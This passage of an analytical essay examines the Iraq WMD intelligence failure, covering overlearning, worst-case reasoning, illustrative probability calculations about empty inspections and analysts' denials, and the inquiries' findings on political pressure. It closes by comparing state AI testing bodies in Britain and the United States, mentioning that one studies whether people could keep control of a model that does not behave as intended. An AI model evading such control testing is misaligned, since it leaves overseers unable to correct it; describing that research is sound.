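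The truth was much stranger, according to the post-war studies that Jervis draws on. Saddam wanted sanctions lifted, which required him to show that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think that he might still have the weapons. Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. Officials did not want to hand over documents about chemical weapons in the war with Iran, in case someone used them in a lawsuit. By late 2002 Saddam had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack, because it already had the military presence it wanted in the region.

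An analyst who suggested all this in 2002 would have had almost no evidence for it. Jervis thinks colleagues might have praised such a paper as imaginative but would not have believed it. This is a serious objection to the idea that red teams would have prevented the error. Israeli intelligence used a red team on Iraq, and it persuaded few people. Jervis also cites psychological research that casts doubt on devil's advocates by comparing people told to argue against a view with people who actually disagree.

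A red team could still have taken the more modest step of asking what else Iraq would have to be doing if it had restarted its programmes, and then checking for signs of it. Jervis gives the example of safety measures. Analysts would have expected to see them around trucks that were producing biological agents, but they saw none. A red team could have noticed that this evidence was missing without having to guess the truth about Saddam.

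### From hypothesis to presumption

The WMD Commission explained the failure without relying much on group psychology. In its view, analysts reasonably started from the hypothesis that Iraq had kept some weapons and wanted more, but over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

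This hardening followed a serious earlier mistake, when the American agencies took a lack of evidence as reassurance. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had one, and that it went far beyond what any intelligence organisation had assessed.

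In the Estimate's introduction, the agencies recalled how limited information had once led them to underestimate Saddam. In 2002 they made the opposite mistake. Jervis calls this overlearning. People who have made a painful error take such care not to repeat it that they become more likely to make the reverse one. The Committee of Privy Counsellors likewise thought that British assessors had over-reacted to earlier underestimates, and it warned about assessments turning into "prevailing wisdom".

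American analysts had more recent lessons of the same kind. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld criticised the agencies' work on foreign missile programmes. According to Jervis, one of its complaints was that analysts had assumed other countries could not adapt goods ostensibly bought for a different purpose. The agencies accepted this and became more ready to take a rocket tube for a centrifuge part. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused them of failing to "connect the dots". The senators thought this had probably strengthened the bias on Iraq.

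Over-correction explains why the intelligence services overestimated the threat from Iraq. They remembered learning in 1991 that they had all underestimated it, which also helps to explain why separate services erred in the same direction. Groupthink does not explain the direction of the error, because pressure to agree can keep a group attached to either an overestimate or an underestimate.

The presumption grew stronger just as the evidence was getting worse. When the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the American agencies lost their best information and had no human source of their own inside the country reporting on its weapons. They relied on satellite images, fragmentary information about purchases, and people who had left Iraq. This should have made analysts less sure, but the Senate committee found that they expected Iraq to take advantage of the inspectors' absence and so played down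 how poor their new sources were.

### Why the empty inspections changed so little

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They visited the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute, which the agencies had named in the Estimate as a place where Iraq could produce biological agents, and found no sign of weapons work. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, American analysts put this down to the inspectors' inexperience in dealing with Iraqi deception. They treated the nuclear inspectors' finding about the aluminium tubes in much the same way.

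Before the inspectors arrived, analysts already had an explanation for why they might find nothing. In the 1990s Iraqi officials had moved materials and records out of the back door while inspectors waited at the front. When Saddam agreed to new inspections, the agencies judged that he did so partly because he was confident he could hide his programmes. In a memo on the supposed biological plants, the CIA noted that the earlier inspectors had searched for years without finding them, and took this to "indicate they are well hidden".

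There were better reasons for caution. Jervis, citing the Butler Review, reports that the inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the leads Britain gave them. The United States may not have shared everything it knew. A failed search also proves little if it would probably have missed weapons that were there. Western services missed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme for years, and they never detected Albania's chemical weapons.

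Even so, the findings should have prompted a reassessment, but neither the American nor the British agencies carried one out. Butler's committee found this "odd", and Jervis agrees. He suspects that many analysts stopped examining the evidence closely once they saw that war was coming.

A small calculation shows how much an empty search should count. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the Iraq case. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden stocks, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that an inspection misses the stocks 80 per cent of the time if they exist, and that each inspection is independent of the others. If there are no stocks, every inspection comes up empty. Each empty inspection therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8, and after ten of them the odds are

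9 × 0.8¹⁰ = 9 × 0.107 = 0.97,

or slightly worse than even. The probability that the stocks exist has fallen to about 49 per cent, although each inspection on its own was more likely than not to miss them.

An analyst who assumes that inspections always miss should multiply the odds by one each time:

9 × 1¹⁰ = 9.

He remains 90 per cent sure after ten empty inspections, and would remain so after a thousand. His arithmetic is correct, but his assumption means from the start that he can learn nothing from the inspections.

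Real inspections are not independent. The same people carry them out, often using tips from the same agencies, and a state that can hide its stocks from one team can probably hide them from the next. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq's concealment is perfect, and otherwise accepts the 80 per cent figure. If stocks exist, the chance of ten empty inspections is then

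(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.107) = 0.554.

The odds fall from 9 to about 5, and the analyst should be about 83 per cent sure that the stocks exist.

In this version, if the stocks exist, ten failed searches raise the chance that they are perfectly concealed from 50 to about 90 per cent. The CIA memo was therefore right that weapons nobody can find are probably well hidden, if they exist. But it was wrong to take their existence as given, because the same searches also make it less likely that they exist.

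An analyst's initial confidence matters as well. An analyst who begins 99 per cent sure that the weapons exist, and accepts that the inspections are independent and miss them 80 per cent of the time, will still be 91 per cent sure after ten inspections find nothing. Strong initial confidence can survive a good deal of contrary evidence even when the analyst weighs that evidence correctly, which is why the excessive confidence of October 2002 did further damage in the following months.

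Like the inspections, the CIA's large effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world found little. Jervis says that nobody considered this failure worth noting, and that officers were unlikely to report that a well-placed person had seen nothing. When the Senate committee asked for intelligence that contradicted the agencies' judgements, the agencies had trouble finding it. Jervis is not surprised, because there is no simple way to search memory or files for things that did not happen.

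### When the worst case becomes the forecast

Fear of another underestimate also encourages worst-case assessment. Butler's committee said that assessors may describe the worst case but must label it as such. Such a label on the JIC's paper of 9 September 2002 would have warned the officials drafting the dossier that parts of the paper described what Iraq might do rather than what it probably had.

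It is the policymaker's job to weigh the harm of missing a real weapon against the harm of preparing for an imaginary one. There is an argument for letting assessments lean towards the worst, because missing a real weapon could lead to many more deaths, and the agencies had just been blamed for missing a real attack. But if an assessor raises a 40 per cent chance to 70 per cent to be safe, and the minister then adds his own margin of safety, they will have counted the same fear twice without either of them knowing it.

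Rovner (2012) offers another explanation for what happened to the worst-case scenarios, that policymakers pressured the agencies. The two explanations are compatible, since an analyst who already fears underestimating a threat needs little encouragement to exaggerate it. Butler's rule would help in either case, because a label makes the exaggeration easier to see.

### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

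Jervis accepts that the analysts made serious and avoidable errors, but he argues that correcting them would have made the agencies less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different conclusion. He thinks the most reasonable assessment in 2002 was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical weapons, and perhaps some biological ones. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal trial.

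The WMD Commission was somewhat harsher. It agreed that the agencies could hardly have discovered what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew, but it thought they could have come "much closer" to the truth and should have been more candid about what they did not know. It also wrote that failing to conclude that Saddam had given up his weapons was one thing, but "not even considering it as a possibility is another", a point Jervis accepts.

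Some evidence supported that possibility. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run much of the weapons effort before he defected in 1995. He told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard the opposite, that the programmes were continuing. Jervis cannot explain why nobody corrected this account or why analysts gave so little weight to what Kamel had said. He adds that the official inquiries also overlooked the question.

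Jervis's conclusion is most convincing for chemical and biological weapons in October 2002. Iraq had possessed both, had not accounted for everything, and had let no inspectors in for almost four years. One defector's word from seven years earlier could not have settled whether Iraq still had them.

This argument is less convincing for the nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau looked at the same evidence in 2002 and reached a different and better conclusion, that the evidence did not make a compelling case. Jervis himself offers a reason to think the CIA might have reached it too. He notes that the nuclear judgement relied heavily on one CIA analyst who decided very early that the tubes were for centrifuges, just as the biological judgement relied heavily on Curveball. With a different analyst in that post and no Curveball, he suggests, the failure would have been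 much smaller.

His argument is also weaker for the months just before the war. By March 2003 the inspectors had been visiting suspected sites for more than three months, and the nuclear inspectors had explained the tubes. Analysts who started from "probably" in October and took these findings seriously could have ended near even odds on the stocks, as in the worked example, and well below that on the nuclear programme.

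Lower confidence might have mattered politically even if the conclusion had stayed the same. Jervis doubts that it would have stopped President Bush, who said he would have gone to war anyway. But he also doubts that the more reluctant supporters of the war, including Powell and many Democratic and Labour politicians, would have backed it if they had known more. Without their support, Bush would have found it harder to begin the war.

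### Hindsight and the cases that went well

Faults in an assessment are easy to find once everyone knows it was wrong. Jervis accuses the senators of relying most on hindsight, by treating the inferences that proved correct as the reasonable ones. They had tried to avoid this by having their staff study the pre-war reports first, but the staff had already lived through a year of headlines about missing weapons and could not forget the outcome.

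Jervis suggests asking whether an inquiry would have written the same report if searchers had found the weapons. He thinks it plainly would not, even though the analysts would still have relied on Curveball without vetting him and the key judgements would still have gone beyond the evidence. Powell's speech to the UN is another test, because he spent days questioning intelligence officials about it and most of the errors survived. If he had not, Jervis writes, critics would have been sure that such questioning would have caught many of the errors.

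Some criticisms of the analysts hold up without hindsight. Before the Estimate, Defense HUMINT had a fabrication notice for one source, and the measurements of Iraq's older rocket tubes were in a 1996 declaration. Analysts could have used both without knowing the outcome. The charge that they should have guessed Saddam had disarmed depends much more on hindsight.

A related problem is that an inquiry into a failure examines only that failure. If it finds that everyone involved shared an assumption, it can't show that this caused the error without checking whether assumptions were less widely shared when the agencies were right. The American inquiries into Iraq made few such comparisons.

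Butler's committee could compare Iraq with more cases, because its terms of reference covered other countries. It examined A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network and the weapons programmes of Libya, Iran and North Korea, and judged that intelligence on all four had been successful. These cases make it harder to argue that British intelligence lacked the ability or the methods to track secret weapons work.

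The four cases are weaker evidence on whether analysts were too ready to believe the worst. All four involved real activity, so an analyst who presumed guilt would have been right each time, and his bias would have looked like good judgement. The bias could have been exposed only where a suspected country had little or nothing to hide, and Iraq was the only such case in Butler's report.

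## Did political pressure shape the estimates?

Analysts who feared underestimating Iraq again already had a reason to lean towards alarm. Their political leaders also wanted an alarming answer, and some had already given one in public. The Arms Control Association noted that, before the agencies had finished the Estimate, Vice President Dick Cheney stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. All three inquiries looked for signs that political pressure had changed the assessments and reported finding none. Some senators who approved the first inquiry's report disagreed with this finding.

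Part of the dispute is about what counts as pressure. An inquiry can correctly find that nobody ordered an analyst to change a conclusion even if, as critics say, analysts knew which conclusions their leaders wanted.

### Four kinds of politicisation

The American political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicisation as an attempt to manipulate intelligence so that it reflects what policymakers prefer. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, calls it direct when leaders intervene to change particular conclusions, with rewards for pliable analysts and threats for the others. It is indirect when they only signal which way they want the estimates to go. The arguments over Iraq involved four practices:

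- Leaders or managers order an analyst to change a finding. Critics of John Bolton, a senior State Department official, accused him in 2005 of trying to remove analysts who would not alter their findings on Cuba and Syria. Wald (2006), in *Analysts and Policymakers*, notes that accounts of what he did varied considerably.
- Officials repeatedly question the conclusions they dislike and accept the ones they like.
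- Analysts censor themselves because they expect a doubt to be unwelcome or to damage their careers.
- Leaders publicise the intelligence that helps their case and leave out the rest.

Leaders can publicize an assessment selectively and leave its content unchanged, so an inquiry can find that the assessments were honest without showing that leaders used them honestly.

Rovner asks why leaders would risk a scandal by manipulating intelligence when they can ignore it. He argues that leaders who have committed themselves to a controversial policy need public support, and that intelligence agencies are uniquely persuasive because people assume they know secrets. The British government's wish to publish its dossier under the JIC's authority fits this explanation. Rovner tested it on American estimates about Vietnam and the Soviet Union, and on how the American and British governments treated intelligence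 before the Iraq war. He found that domestic politics explained politicisation better than the organisation of the agencies or the personalities of leaders did.

### What the inquiries found and how they looked

The Senate's finding covers attempts to "coerce, influence or pressure" analysts, as quoted in PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). One basis for the finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, was that no analyst reported changing a conclusion because of pressure.

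| | Finding on pressure | How the inquiry looked |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee | No evidence that officials tried to make analysts change their judgements on Iraq's weapons | Interviews with analysts and their managers |
| Committee of Privy Counsellors | No evidence that the policy aims of senior officials had pulled the JIC's judgements in any direction | Comparison of JIC papers with the intelligence beneath them, including reports the agencies had rejected |
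| WMD Commission | The agencies neither made nor changed any judgement in response to political pressure, but the conventional wisdom about Saddam affected their analysis | Detailed questioning of the analysts, the officers who managed the Estimate and the CIA's ombudsman |

The British Committee of Privy Counsellors obtained a full list of the relevant reports, so it could see whether the JIC had ignored inconvenient ones and did not have to rely only on people admitting that they had given way to pressure. This was a good check on how reports were used in assessments. It was less useful for detecting pressure earlier, when SIS was urgently seeking new reports on Iraq and trusting untried sources more than usual.

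Another British inquiry had been less categorical about the dossier. In January 2004 Lord Hutton, a judge, reported on the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had been a source for a BBC story about the dossier. Hutton could not completely rule out that Blair's wish for a strong document had subconsciously influenced Scarlett and the other JIC members. Butler's committee thought that taking responsibility for the dossier must have strained the JIC's neutrality.

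Sir John Chilcot, who had sat on Butler's committee, then led a much longer inquiry into the war. In 2016 he reported finding no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But he found that the government had presented its judgements with more certainty than the intelligence justified. In his foreword to the dossier, Blair had written that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot concluded that the JIC should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

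Rovner calls this kind of relationship *excessive harmony*, in which intelligence officials don't challenge policymakers' beliefs and policymakers don't criticise the officials' conclusions. It can arise without political pressure. Chilcot found that neither the JIC nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

In the United States, the presidential commission's finding suited the President who had appointed it. Patricia Wald, a retired judge who served on the commission and agreed with its findings, wrote that it was "distinctly to the Administration's advantage" to help show that the intelligence had been faulty. She thought this was one reason the White House accepted the report so warmly. This advantage does not show that the finding was wrong, and the commissioners, who came from both parties, were unanimous. But they had no authority to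 examine what officials had done with the intelligence, so they could criticise the agencies far more freely than they could criticise the White House.

### What the analysts' denials are worth

According to the WMD Commission, the analysts "universally" said that political pressure had never caused them to change a judgement. Many added that they did not see how they could have reached any other conclusion from the evidence they had. The former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said that policymakers "never once applied any pressure" for a particular answer on Iraq. His testimony is more credible because his bureau had dissented on the nuclear programme, so he had no mistaken nuclear judgement to excuse.

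Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, accused both the Senate committee and the commission of overlooking evidence of politicisation, according to a Reuters story in Truthdig's *Former U.S. Spy Chief*. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them directly would uncover only the crudest pressure. He also thought analysts were unlikely to admit that politics had swayed them, since this would be more shameful than an ordinary mistake. In his view, they had worked under strong political pressure that always pushed in the same direction, and some had yielded to it without realising.

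The value of a denial therefore depends on which practice an inquiry is looking for. Imagine that an inquiry interviews ten analysts and all of them deny that pressure affected their work. If their managers had ordered them to change a finding, each might have a 30 per cent chance of saying so. The chance that all ten would keep quiet is then

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028,

or about 3 per cent. But if they had bent without noticing, each might have only a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, and the chance of ten denials is

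0.98¹⁰ = 0.82,

or 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, and colleagues who fear the same boss may all keep quiet together, which would make the denials less informative about orders. Even so, interviews are much better at ruling out orders than at ruling out self-censorship.

The commission's own report contains some evidence of self-censorship. An Energy Department analyst said that the department had faced no political pressure, direct or indirect, to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But he also said that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding it. The department had other reasons for voting that Iraq was, including the Niger reports. Still, the timing of a war has no bearing on whether a nuclear programme exists, so it should not have affected the department's answer.

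Another witness, the National Intelligence Officer for the Near East and South Asia, told the commission about a "zeitgeist" of policymakers' interest in Iraq's weapons and a growing conviction among analysts that war was inevitable. But he said this climate had not determined the analysts' conclusions, and that he did not see how they could have reached different ones. The commission identified him only by his post, which Pillar held at the time. His testimony is compatible with Pillar's later criticism if the climate mainly affected how confident analysts were and how hard they looked for contrary evidence. It is harder to reconcile with a claim that politics produced the basic belief that Iraq had the weapons.

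In an April 2004 staff survey, 7 per cent of analysts at the CIA's weapons analysis centre said they had experienced or observed a judgement being changed there to suit a customer's preference. The commission reported this figure in an endnote. The survey was not specifically about Iraq, and several analysts may have been describing the same incident. It still shows that some analysts would report such changes in a survey, though none of those the commission interviewed said their own judgements on Iraq had been changed in this way. In the same survey, 17 per cent said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, a lower share than the 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical directorate.

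The commissioners found no politicisation, even under the CIA's broad definition, which includes unintentionally skewing judgements to support a policy. However, they also found that the approach of war had made analysts more willing to assume the worst and to accept dubious information. If those habits made the assessments more favourable to war, they come close to meeting that definition, even though the analysts believed what they wrote.

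### Questions that kept coming back

Three Democratic senators, Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, attached additional views to the Senate report. They argued that officials had pressured analysts by publicly declaring their own conclusions before the Estimate and by "repetitively tasking" analysts to revise their judgements, according to the Arms Control Association. Rockefeller told reporters that the committee had defined pressure too narrowly. He added that the CIA ombudsman considered the "hammering on analysts" greater than anything the ombudsman had seen in 32 years of service.

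The ombudsman, who investigates complaints of politicisation inside the CIA, also told the WMD Commission that analysts on Iraq had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history. He meant the pressure of producing so much, for so long, for such senior people, and he found that it had not altered their judgements. Rockefeller and the commission so drew opposite conclusions from the same witness.

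The clearest examples of repeated questioning concern terrorism. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials, especially from the Defense Department, kept sending analysts back to old reports to look for missed links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In August 2002 staff from the office of Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, attended an intelligence meeting on the subject and criticised the CIA for not finding a link. The Democrats called this clear evidence of politicisation. Several analysts said it was unusual for such officials to attend, but none said they had changed a conclusion because of it.

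The WMD Commission defended policymakers' right to question the evidence hard, even when they dislike a conclusion or want support for a policy. This is reasonable, and more questions from officials about Curveball would have helped. But questioning can still bias the assessments if officials apply it only to unwelcome answers. Analysts who must recheck every finding of "no link" will eventually find the mistakes that hid a link, while the mistakes that exaggerated the threat will survive. The assessments will then shift in one direction, even if each correction is honest.

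Repeated questions can also make a subject look more important. The commission noted that when a senior reader asked the President's briefers a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another article in the same format. One official's questions could therefore put many articles about Iraq in the briefings and influence how seriously other officials took the threat.

### What happened to analysts who doubted Curveball

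The best evidence that analysts could suffer for dissenting comes from after the invasion. One of the CIA's biological weapons analysts investigated Curveball's story in Iraq and argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. According to the WMD Commission, the analyst's office director "read [him] the riot act" and accused him of "making waves" and being biased. The analyst said he was later asked to leave the weapons centre. A chemical weapons analyst who pressed the CIA to reassess its judgements was also told to leave.

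The biological weapons analyst said that managers were slow to give up Curveball's reports partly because they worried how this would look to the "Seventh Floor" and "downtown", meaning the CIA's leaders and the White House. The CIA's Inspector General gave other reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted to wait for the Iraq Survey Group to finish, the agency was still trying to interview Curveball, and its biological weapons analysts disagreed with one another. The commission noted that by March 2005, a year after it questioned Curveball, the CIA had still not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological programme.

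The biological weapons analyst had taken his concerns to the ombudsman in November 2003. The ombudsman considered only whether anyone had pressured analysts to change their analysis, and concluded that nobody had. He passed the matter to the head of the CIA's analytical directorate, who explained to the analysts why the agency did not need a reassessment. The WMD Commission cited this investigation to support its own finding. But the investigation dealt with the slow correction of the error after the war and revealed little about how analysts wrote the Estimate a year earlier.

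These events came after the Estimate, so they cannot have influenced it, but they show that managers punished the kind of dissent that could have exposed the error. The commission judged that some analysts before the war had expected conclusions outside the consensus to be unwelcome. It blamed poor management and bureaucratic inertia more than politics, but an analyst who keeps quiet to protect his career may not know whether his manager is defending a theory, the agency's reputation or the President's policy.

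### Did the judgements harden before the policy did?

If leaders who wanted a war caused the mistaken judgements, the judgements should have become firmer after the leaders had turned towards war. The dates give a mixed answer:

| Judgement | When it became firmer | Main evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes are for centrifuges | April 2001, in the CIA's first paper | The tubes' material and dimensions |
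| Iraq is making biological agents | Between December 2000 and October 2001 | Curveball's reports |
| Iraq has resumed chemical production and has up to 500 tons of agent | Between October 2001 and October 2002 | Satellite images of trucks in spring 2002 |
| The JIC's firmer view of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons | August and September 2002 | A few new human reports and the JIC's own judgement |

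The tubes argument and Curveball's story both predate the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made an invasion politically possible. Curveball's reports began reaching Washington under President Clinton. Pressure for war therefore cannot explain how either claim began, though it could have discouraged analysts from abandoning them.

The judgements about chemical weapons and the British judgements became firmer around the time the two governments were preparing for a confrontation. As late as October 2001, the US Army's ground intelligence centre put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 10 to 100 tons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the shift from earlier assessments to the Estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers' views.

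The chemical judgement also has a less sinister explanation. A senior CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's fabricated reports of a biological programme pushed them the other way, because they thought that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

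Wald notes that some of the increase in trucks in the satellite images probably came from photographing the sites more often. If a truck appears in one of every five photographs of a depot, ten photographs a year will show two trucks and thirty will show six, even if nothing at the depot has changed. If leaders' interest in Iraq prompted the extra coverage, it distorted this evidence without anyone pressuring an analyst.

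### What other countries' services show

Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had the weapons. Germany's government refused to join the invasion, yet its intelligence service officially stood behind Curveball's reports. The government did not need those reports to justify a war, so political pressure for war does not explain why the service took him seriously.

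This agreement was not entirely independent, because the services shared reports and, according to the WMD Commission, sometimes their analysis. An American analyst influenced by politics could therefore have affected what a foreign service believed.

The comparison also can't show whether American and British assessors were more confident than the evidence allowed, because it tests only the general belief that Iraq had kept some weapons, which was plausible from Iraq's history alone. A foreign service could think Iraq probably had some old chemical shells without accepting the Estimate's claim that Iraq had resumed production.

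Australia, which joined the invasion, allows a closer comparison because its two assessment agencies depended heavily on the same American and British reports. The Office of National Assessments advised the Prime Minister, while the Defence Intelligence Organisation served the defence department and the armed forces. A parliamentary committee reported in 2004 that both had been more cautious than their allies. But the Office's language became abruptly firmer in mid-September 2002, while the defence agency remained more sceptical. The committee thought the Office might have been responding, at least unconsciously, to the direction of policy.

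Philip Flood, a former head of the Office, examined the agencies for the government later that year and found no evidence of political influence. The difference between the agencies' assessments does not prove him wrong, because they wrote for different readers and had different expertise. But it shows that the firmer language was a choice, since assessors in an allied government could read much the same intelligence and remain more doubtful.

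### Why did the CIA resist on al-Qaeda?

Jervis bases much of his case against the pressure thesis on a comparison between the CIA's assessments of Iraq's weapons and its assessments of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda. The Bush administration wanted evidence of an alliance with al-Qaeda at least as much as it wanted evidence of weapons. The CIA reported several contacts during the 1990s but no formal relationship, and it found no evidence that Iraq had helped with an al-Qaeda attack. Jervis argues that if pressure had determined the assessments, they would have moved towards what the administration wanted, but that on terrorism "they never did".

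A reviewer pointed out that Jami Miscik, who headed the CIA's analysts, once threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing her. Jervis replied that her complaint was about terrorism, not weapons. The political scientist Daniel Nexon was not persuaded. In Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), he argued that officials are more likely to threaten resignation over a point they think they can win. An agency could therefore resist pressure over al-Qaeda and still give in to it over weapons.

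Nexon's objection shows that the comparison is not decisive, but it does not show that the CIA gave in to pressure on weapons. The analysts had less to concede on weapons because they already believed Iraq had them, whereas they had no similar belief in an alliance with al-Qaeda. Pressure towards an answer people already half believe is much harder to detect than pressure towards one they reject, because it feels like encouragement.

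The CIA was not completely consistent even on al-Qaeda. In June 2002 its counterterrorism centre wrote a paper that was "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The CIA's regional analysts complained that it went too far and that nobody had consulted them. The ombudsman attributed the quarrel to bad relations between the two offices. The paper at least stated that it was stretching the evidence, while the Estimate used worst-case reasoning about weapons without saying so.

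### What leaders did with the intelligence

In July 2004 the Senate committee postponed the question of how officials had used the intelligence. In *Senate Intelligence Committee Report*, Levin (2004) called the criticism of the CIA accurate but only "half of the picture".

In September 2006, the Senate Intelligence Committee published part of the second half of its inquiry, which compared pre-war assessments with what investigators had learned in Iraq. It found that Saddam had distrusted al-Qaeda and refused its requests for help, so the CIA's doubts about an alliance had been justified.

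The last reports followed in June 2008. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, Rockefeller, by then the committee's chairman, said that the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". But the report itself found that intelligence generally supported what leaders had said about Iraq's weapons, although they had often left out the agencies' uncertainties and disagreements. It also found that intelligence did not support their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Most of the committee's Republicans opposed the report, which makes it less authoritative than the unanimous report of 2004, but anyone can check its main comparison against the speeches and the declassified assessments.

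The uranium claim shows how a caveat could disappear inside the White House. In October 2002 Tenet had the claim removed from a speech Bush gave in Cincinnati, but it appeared in the State of the Union address three months later. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a senator asked how the National Security Council officials who had heard Tenet's concerns could have let it back in. The CIA shares the blame because it let the second speech pass.

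The administration did not need the Estimate to make its case. Congress requested it, and according to Pillar, quoted in Duck of Minerva, neither Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole document at the time. This makes it less likely that the White House set out to shape the Estimate in particular. But in May 2002, four months before the request that led to the Estimate, the White House had assigned the National Intelligence Council to prepare a public White Paper on Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission reported that the council's officers later tried to harmonise this paper with the secret Estimate, and that phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the Estimate's key judgements as a result. Nobody has shown that this effect was intentional.

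A British memorandum of July 2002 records the head of SIS as reporting, after talks in Washington, that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed" around a policy of war. Critics treated it as proof of politicisation when it leaked in 2005. Wald observed that it does not record who told the SIS head what. The memorandum is good evidence of how a senior ally understood the mood in Washington, but it does not identify any changed assessment.

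### A chairman with nothing left to gain

Butler's committee found no distortion in the JIC's assessments but wanted better protection against pressure. It saw a strong case for a JIC chairman who had dealt with ministers in a very senior role and who was "demonstrably beyond influence", and thus probably in his last post. A chairman who expects another government job may hesitate to disappoint the people who will decide whether he gets it. Experience with ministers should also make it easier for him to tell a prime minister that the evidence is weak.

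The word "demonstrably" matters because the public must be able to trust a chairman's independence without seeing his private conversations. While the committee was at work, the government chose Scarlett as the next head of SIS. The committee said it had a high regard for him and hoped he would not withdraw. But anyone who suspected that he had strengthened the dossier to please Blair could point to the promotion, and Scarlett had no way to prove them wrong.

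The proposal has limits. A retiring official may still want an honour, or may simply share the prime minister's views. The rule also protects only the chairman, while the doubts about Curveball faded among people much lower down. A fully independent chairman would probably also have believed that Iraq had weapons, so the rule could not have corrected that mistake.

The former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau told the WMD Commission that an intelligence chief has to be close to the President for his work to matter, but that if he becomes part of the President's team, his analysts may stop offering dissenting views. Butler's solution was to keep the chairman close to ministers but remove one of his reasons for pleasing them.

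### What the evidence can exclude

The evidence makes it very unlikely that leaders ordered analysts to invent or reverse the main weapons judgements. Dozens of people, including officials from agencies that had dissented, would have had to keep quiet about such an order through several inquiries. The tubes argument and Curveball's reports also began too early for pressure for war to have been their origin.

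The inquiries' interviews with analysts cannot rule out that pressure made the assessments firmer. The chemical judgement and the British assessments became firmer in the same months as the policy did, and ordinary mistakes and political influence would both have made them more alarming. The interviews also cannot show whether the agencies would have reconsidered in early 2003, when the inspectors were finding nothing, if an invasion had not been so close. The analysts themselves may not know the answer to either question.

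A CIA history published in 1998 concluded that White House pressure had helped lead the agency's director to override his analysts' findings on Vietnam thirty years earlier. No comparable evidence has emerged about Iraq's weapons, though historians may eventually learn more from drafts and private correspondence. The Energy Department's reluctance to contradict the nuclear judgement before a war remains the most specific sign that politics affected an agency's position, but the official who described it denied that anyone had applied pressure.

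## What do state AI testing bodies do?

A state AI testing body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and the European Union's AI Office has a related job with much stronger legal powers. Their staff judge dangers for people who must decide how to respond, much as intelligence analysts do. But AI testers can usually examine the models directly, while analysts could seldom examine the weapons they thought Iraq had.

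### The British and American bodies

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality, and only governments can run tests that draw on very sensitive national security knowledge. The institute studies how much models help with cyber-attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and whether people could keep control of a model that did not behave as intended.

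The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Its parent is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to be the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems.

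| | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of the British institute's number |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
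| Publication | Publishes some test results | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |

The British figures are the institute's own, from mid-2026. Estimates of the funding gap differ. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British budget at almost six times the American one, while in November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put it at about eight times. The staff comparison also comes from Transformer.

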